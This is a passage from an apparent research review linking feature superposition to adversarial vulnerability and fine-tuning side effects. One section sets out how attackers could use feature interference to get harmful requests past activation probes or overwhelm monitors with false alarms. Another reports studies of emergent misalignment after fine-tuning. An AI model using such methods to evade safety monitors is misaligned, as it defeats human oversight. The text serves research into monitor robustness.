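Making features rarer changes the inputs as well as the network, so the inputs might have caused the increase. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Vulnerability and the number of features per dimension correlated at about 0.99. They argue that rarer features should, if anything, make a network less vulnerable, because fewer ReLUs are active to transmit a perturbation.

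They also ran the experiment in the other direction, using adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs as well as ordinary ones. For features of the same rarity, the resulting networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

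The number of features per dimension does not seem to fully explain a network's vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis found that vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, and that adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. They conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others.

The effect of adversarial training on superposition is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it could be a by-product of the network dropping features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop the features that perturbations easily disrupt, which leaves fewer to share the layer. Elimadi tested this by giving the toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the strong ones 30 times as large. The adversarially trained network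 dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of feature rarity tested, while an ordinary network dropped none at the two levels where features were rarest.

The design makes this result almost inevitable. At the rarest level, the permitted perturbation was about five times the strength of a typical active weak feature, so an attacker could easily erase or imitate one. Dropping a weak feature also adds only about 1/900 as much squared error as dropping a strong one. Even a layer with a dimension for every feature would pass on false changes to weak features, so adversarial training might remove those features without superposition. The network also kept 30 features in 20 dimensions, so it became more robust without giving up superposition altogether.

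### A dimension for every class

Stevinson and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that overlap can cause vulnerability. In their main experiment, each input contains some evidence for each of several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes.

In this task, unlike with photographs, the researchers can recalculate the correct answer after a perturbation, so they can tell whether the network made an error or the perturbation changed the correct answer.

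When they gave the layer as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions settled at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. As they added classes without widening the layer, accuracy under attack fell steadily. In the narrow layers, the perturbations found by a standard search closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between class directions, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. Random perturbations had a similarity of about zero.

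Shi and colleagues point out that the attacks stopped when the number of dimensions rose to match the number of classes. The experiment therefore does not show how a layer of fixed width could hold more features than dimensions and still be safe.

Stevinson and colleagues also suggest that an attack developed on one network often works on another because the two networks have learned similar arrangements of class directions. They trained networks from different random weights and varied how strongly the evidence for different classes was correlated. With independent evidence, the class directions were arranged differently each time, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred.

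### Image classifiers

Real classifiers have many nonlinear layers, so their overlaps are harder to connect to attacks. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which are image classifiers built like language models, with a narrow layer just before the final one. They asked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted the side effects of a successful attack. For example, one perturbation that made a model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

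The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects. The researchers left out the original class and the class the network gave instead, because including them would have inflated the correlation.

| Dataset | One dimension per five classes | One dimension per class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.33 |

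These correlations describe the form of the attacks, not how often they succeed. Shi and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 transformers' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly constant as the layer narrowed. So giving every class its own dimension removed most of the predicted pattern but, unlike in the simple task, did not make the networks safe. The remaining vulnerability could come from overlap in earlier layers or from something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to create vulnerability but may not be necessary for it.

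The same pattern appeared in transformers without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in activations from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay, a common training setting, may therefore increase overlap even in a layer that looks wide enough to avoid it.

Gorton and Lewis looked for a link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in ResNet18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They could not measure superposition directly, so they trained SAEs on the activations. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of normally trained ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they cannot think of another explanation. But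 a network that ignores fine detail might have less varied activations, which would also be easier to reconstruct.

They also found that perturbed images activated more latents than ordinary ones. In the network's last stage, a strong attack raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 351, while a weaker attack raised it only to 128. We would expect this if attacks worked by activating many interfering features. The increase could also occur because the perturbed images produce activations unlike those the SAEs learned to reconstruct.

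*Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports results that conflict with the idea that robustness always requires less superposition. It estimates the number of features from how evenly an SAE's latents share the total activation. Four latents with equal shares count as four features, but if one has 70% and the others 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Adversarial training sometimes raised this count and sometimes lowered it:

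- On tasks with two classes, the count rose to as much as twice its original level.
- On tasks with ten classes, it fell by up to 60%.
- Networks with only eight units in their single hidden layer lost features, while those with 512 units gained them.
- In a ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the count in the later layers rose to as much as four times its original level.

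The paper's explanation is that networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while crowded networks have to drop some features. This could reconcile its results with those of Gorton and Lewis, since telling 1,000 classes apart is a demanding task for a ResNet18. Adding features also doesn't necessarily increase overlap, because a layer with spare dimensions can add features at right angles to its existing ones.

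The measure depends on an SAE finding the right features, and it can rise merely because activity becomes more evenly spread. The paper also doesn't explain some patterns, including cases where mild adversarial training raised the count and stronger training reduced it below its starting point. These studies make overlap a plausible cause of vulnerability in image classifiers, but they don't show how much of the vulnerability it causes.

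### Random damage and deliberate damage

Older work suggests that spreading information across units makes a network more robust to one kind of image corruption and less robust to another. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, used the same penalty on class selectivity as in their study of accuracy, then tested the networks on images with natural corruption, such as blur or noise, and with adversarial perturbations.

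Less selective networks were more robust to natural corruption. For a ResNet18, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 kinds of corruption. But the less selective networks were less robust to adversarial perturbations. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), an earlier version of the study, found that small changes to the input also caused larger changes in the output of these networks.

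Leavitt and Morcos suggest that units in less selective networks take part more consistently in the response to every image, which gives an attacker more units to manipulate. For example, if a network averages a signal over 100 units, independent noise in the units has only a tenth of its original effect, but a perturbation that pushes all 100 units in the same direction has its full effect.

The same reasoning limits what we can infer from the brain. Johnston and colleagues showed that mixed codes can protect against random noise, but not that they protect against an attacker who searches for weaknesses. The experiments of Leavitt and Morcos also do not show that specialised units would protect a model from attack, because they concern class selectivity, which is different from monosemanticity.

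### When the monitor has an adversary

A probe's error rate on ordinary conversations measures average interference, but an attacker benefits from the worst case. In the earlier estimate for a single probe, interference hid an active feature on about one input in 1,500. That miss rate would be low for ordinary use. But someone who knew nothing about the model could send 1,000 versions of a harmful request, each with unrelated interference, and have a nearly even chance of getting at least one past the probe. An attacker who knew how the model's features overlap might need far fewer attempts.

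An attacker could also use interference to cause false alarms. If harmless conversations that combine certain topics set off the monitor, the attacker could send many of them to overwhelm the people or the slower classifier checking its alarms.

To succeed, an attack must hide the request from the probe while leaving the model able to act on it. If interference also hides the harmful feature from the model's later layers, the model may not interpret the request correctly. An attack is dangerous when later layers can still read something that the probe cannot, as a nonlinear decoder could in the five-feature example.

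Researchers have shown that they can shift a model's activations so that a probe misses them. This can happen without superposition, since a probe may also rely on a misleading cue in its training data. To test whether superposition is responsible, researchers would have to change how much features overlap while keeping the training data and the probe's ordinary accuracy the same.

Vision transformers trained from different random weights developed similar overlaps, apparently because some classes share visual features. If language models trained on similar text do the same, an attacker could study a public model to find weaknesses in a monitor on a private one. Two probes on similar models might also fail on the same inputs, so adding the second would provide less protection than one would expect from their separate error rates. Stevinson and colleagues directly tested attack transfer only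 in their simple networks, so this remains a hypothesis for language models.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

Overlap may also spread the effects of training from one feature to another. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on deliberately insecure code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found the same effect under a range of other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

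Minegishi and colleagues (2026) attribute these side effects to overlapping features. Suppose fine-tuning strengthens feature i by adding a·wᵢ to a layer's vector. The reading of any other feature j then changes by a(wᵢ · wⱼ), so features with nearby directions become stronger too. If a feature for insecure code lies close to one for malice, fine-tuning that strengthens the insecure-code feature could also strengthen the malice feature.

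To test this, Minegishi and colleagues removed the training examples closest to features linked to harmful behaviour. Misaligned outputs fell by about a third, from 87 to 57. Removing examples at random had much less effect, so the smaller dataset does not explain the result.

This control does not rule out that the examples closest to harmful features were simply the most harmful ones, and that removing them helped for that reason alone. Features can also have similar directions because they are related in meaning, as the features for "December" and "Christmas" did in the networks Prieto and colleagues studied. A wider layer would not necessarily separate such features.

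Other work explains the side effects without relying on overlap. Wang and colleagues trace them to features for personas, the characters a model can adopt. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) finds that a model can learn only the narrow behaviour if training includes an extra penalty. Without the penalty, the model becomes generally misaligned. This general solution has a lower loss and is more stable when perturbed. Since a narrow solution exists, overlap cannot make the wider harm inevitable, though it could still make it more likely.

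### Less overlap at the same size

Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is a main cause of adversarial vulnerability, developers face an unavoidable trade-off, because removing superposition to make a network more robust would also stop it from behaving like a larger one. The limit on total capacity supports this argument, since giving some features more capacity in a full layer leaves less for others.

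But a monitor may need protection for only a few features. In one experiment, Stevinson and colleagues kept the direction of one class at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. By the formula above, a feature with its own dimension would receive no false signal from the rest of the layer. Reserving one of 4,096 dimensions for a property such as deception would use less than 0.03% of the layer's capacity.

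That arrangement would protect the reading in only one layer. Interference in an earlier layer could still activate the deception feature wrongly or prevent it from activating. A developer would also first have to find a single direction that represents deception, which is difficult because of the problems with labelling examples.

The existing experiments don't separate the effects of lower overlap on the model as a whole from the effects of other changes. Stevinson and colleagues removed the overlap by providing more dimensions per class. Elimadi's networks became more robust by dropping features, and adversarial training may change much more in a network than its overlaps. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* proposes a more direct experiment: limiting superposition through the network's architecture and then measuring robustness. Shi and colleagues still regard it as an open question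 whether a model of fixed size can reduce the overlap between its features without losing capability. Researchers would therefore need to compare models of the same size and test their capabilities as well as their resistance to attack.
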